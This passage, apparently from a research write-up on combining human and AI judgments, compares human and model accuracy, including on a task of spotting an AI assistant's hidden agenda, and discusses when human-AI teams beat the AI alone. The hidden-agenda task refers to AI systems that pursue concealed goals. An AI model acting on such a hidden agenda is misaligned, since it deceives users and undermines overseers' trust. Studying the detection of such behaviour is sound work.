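| Spotting an AI assistant's hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% |

On the short factual questions, even a perfect team could gain at most 1.7 points, so the rival explanation is enough by itself. On the hidden-agenda task, people did slightly better than the model, so they must have been right on some items it got wrong. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports a similar pattern in predicting the results of neuroscience studies, where language models did slightly better than people but the two made errors on different items.

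Better models will leave fewer cases where people can improve on the AI, but they do not remove the human errors. In the fact-checking estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of labour gains little over the AI alone because there are so few of these cases, and letting people make every decision lowers accuracy because they misuse the AI's predictions.
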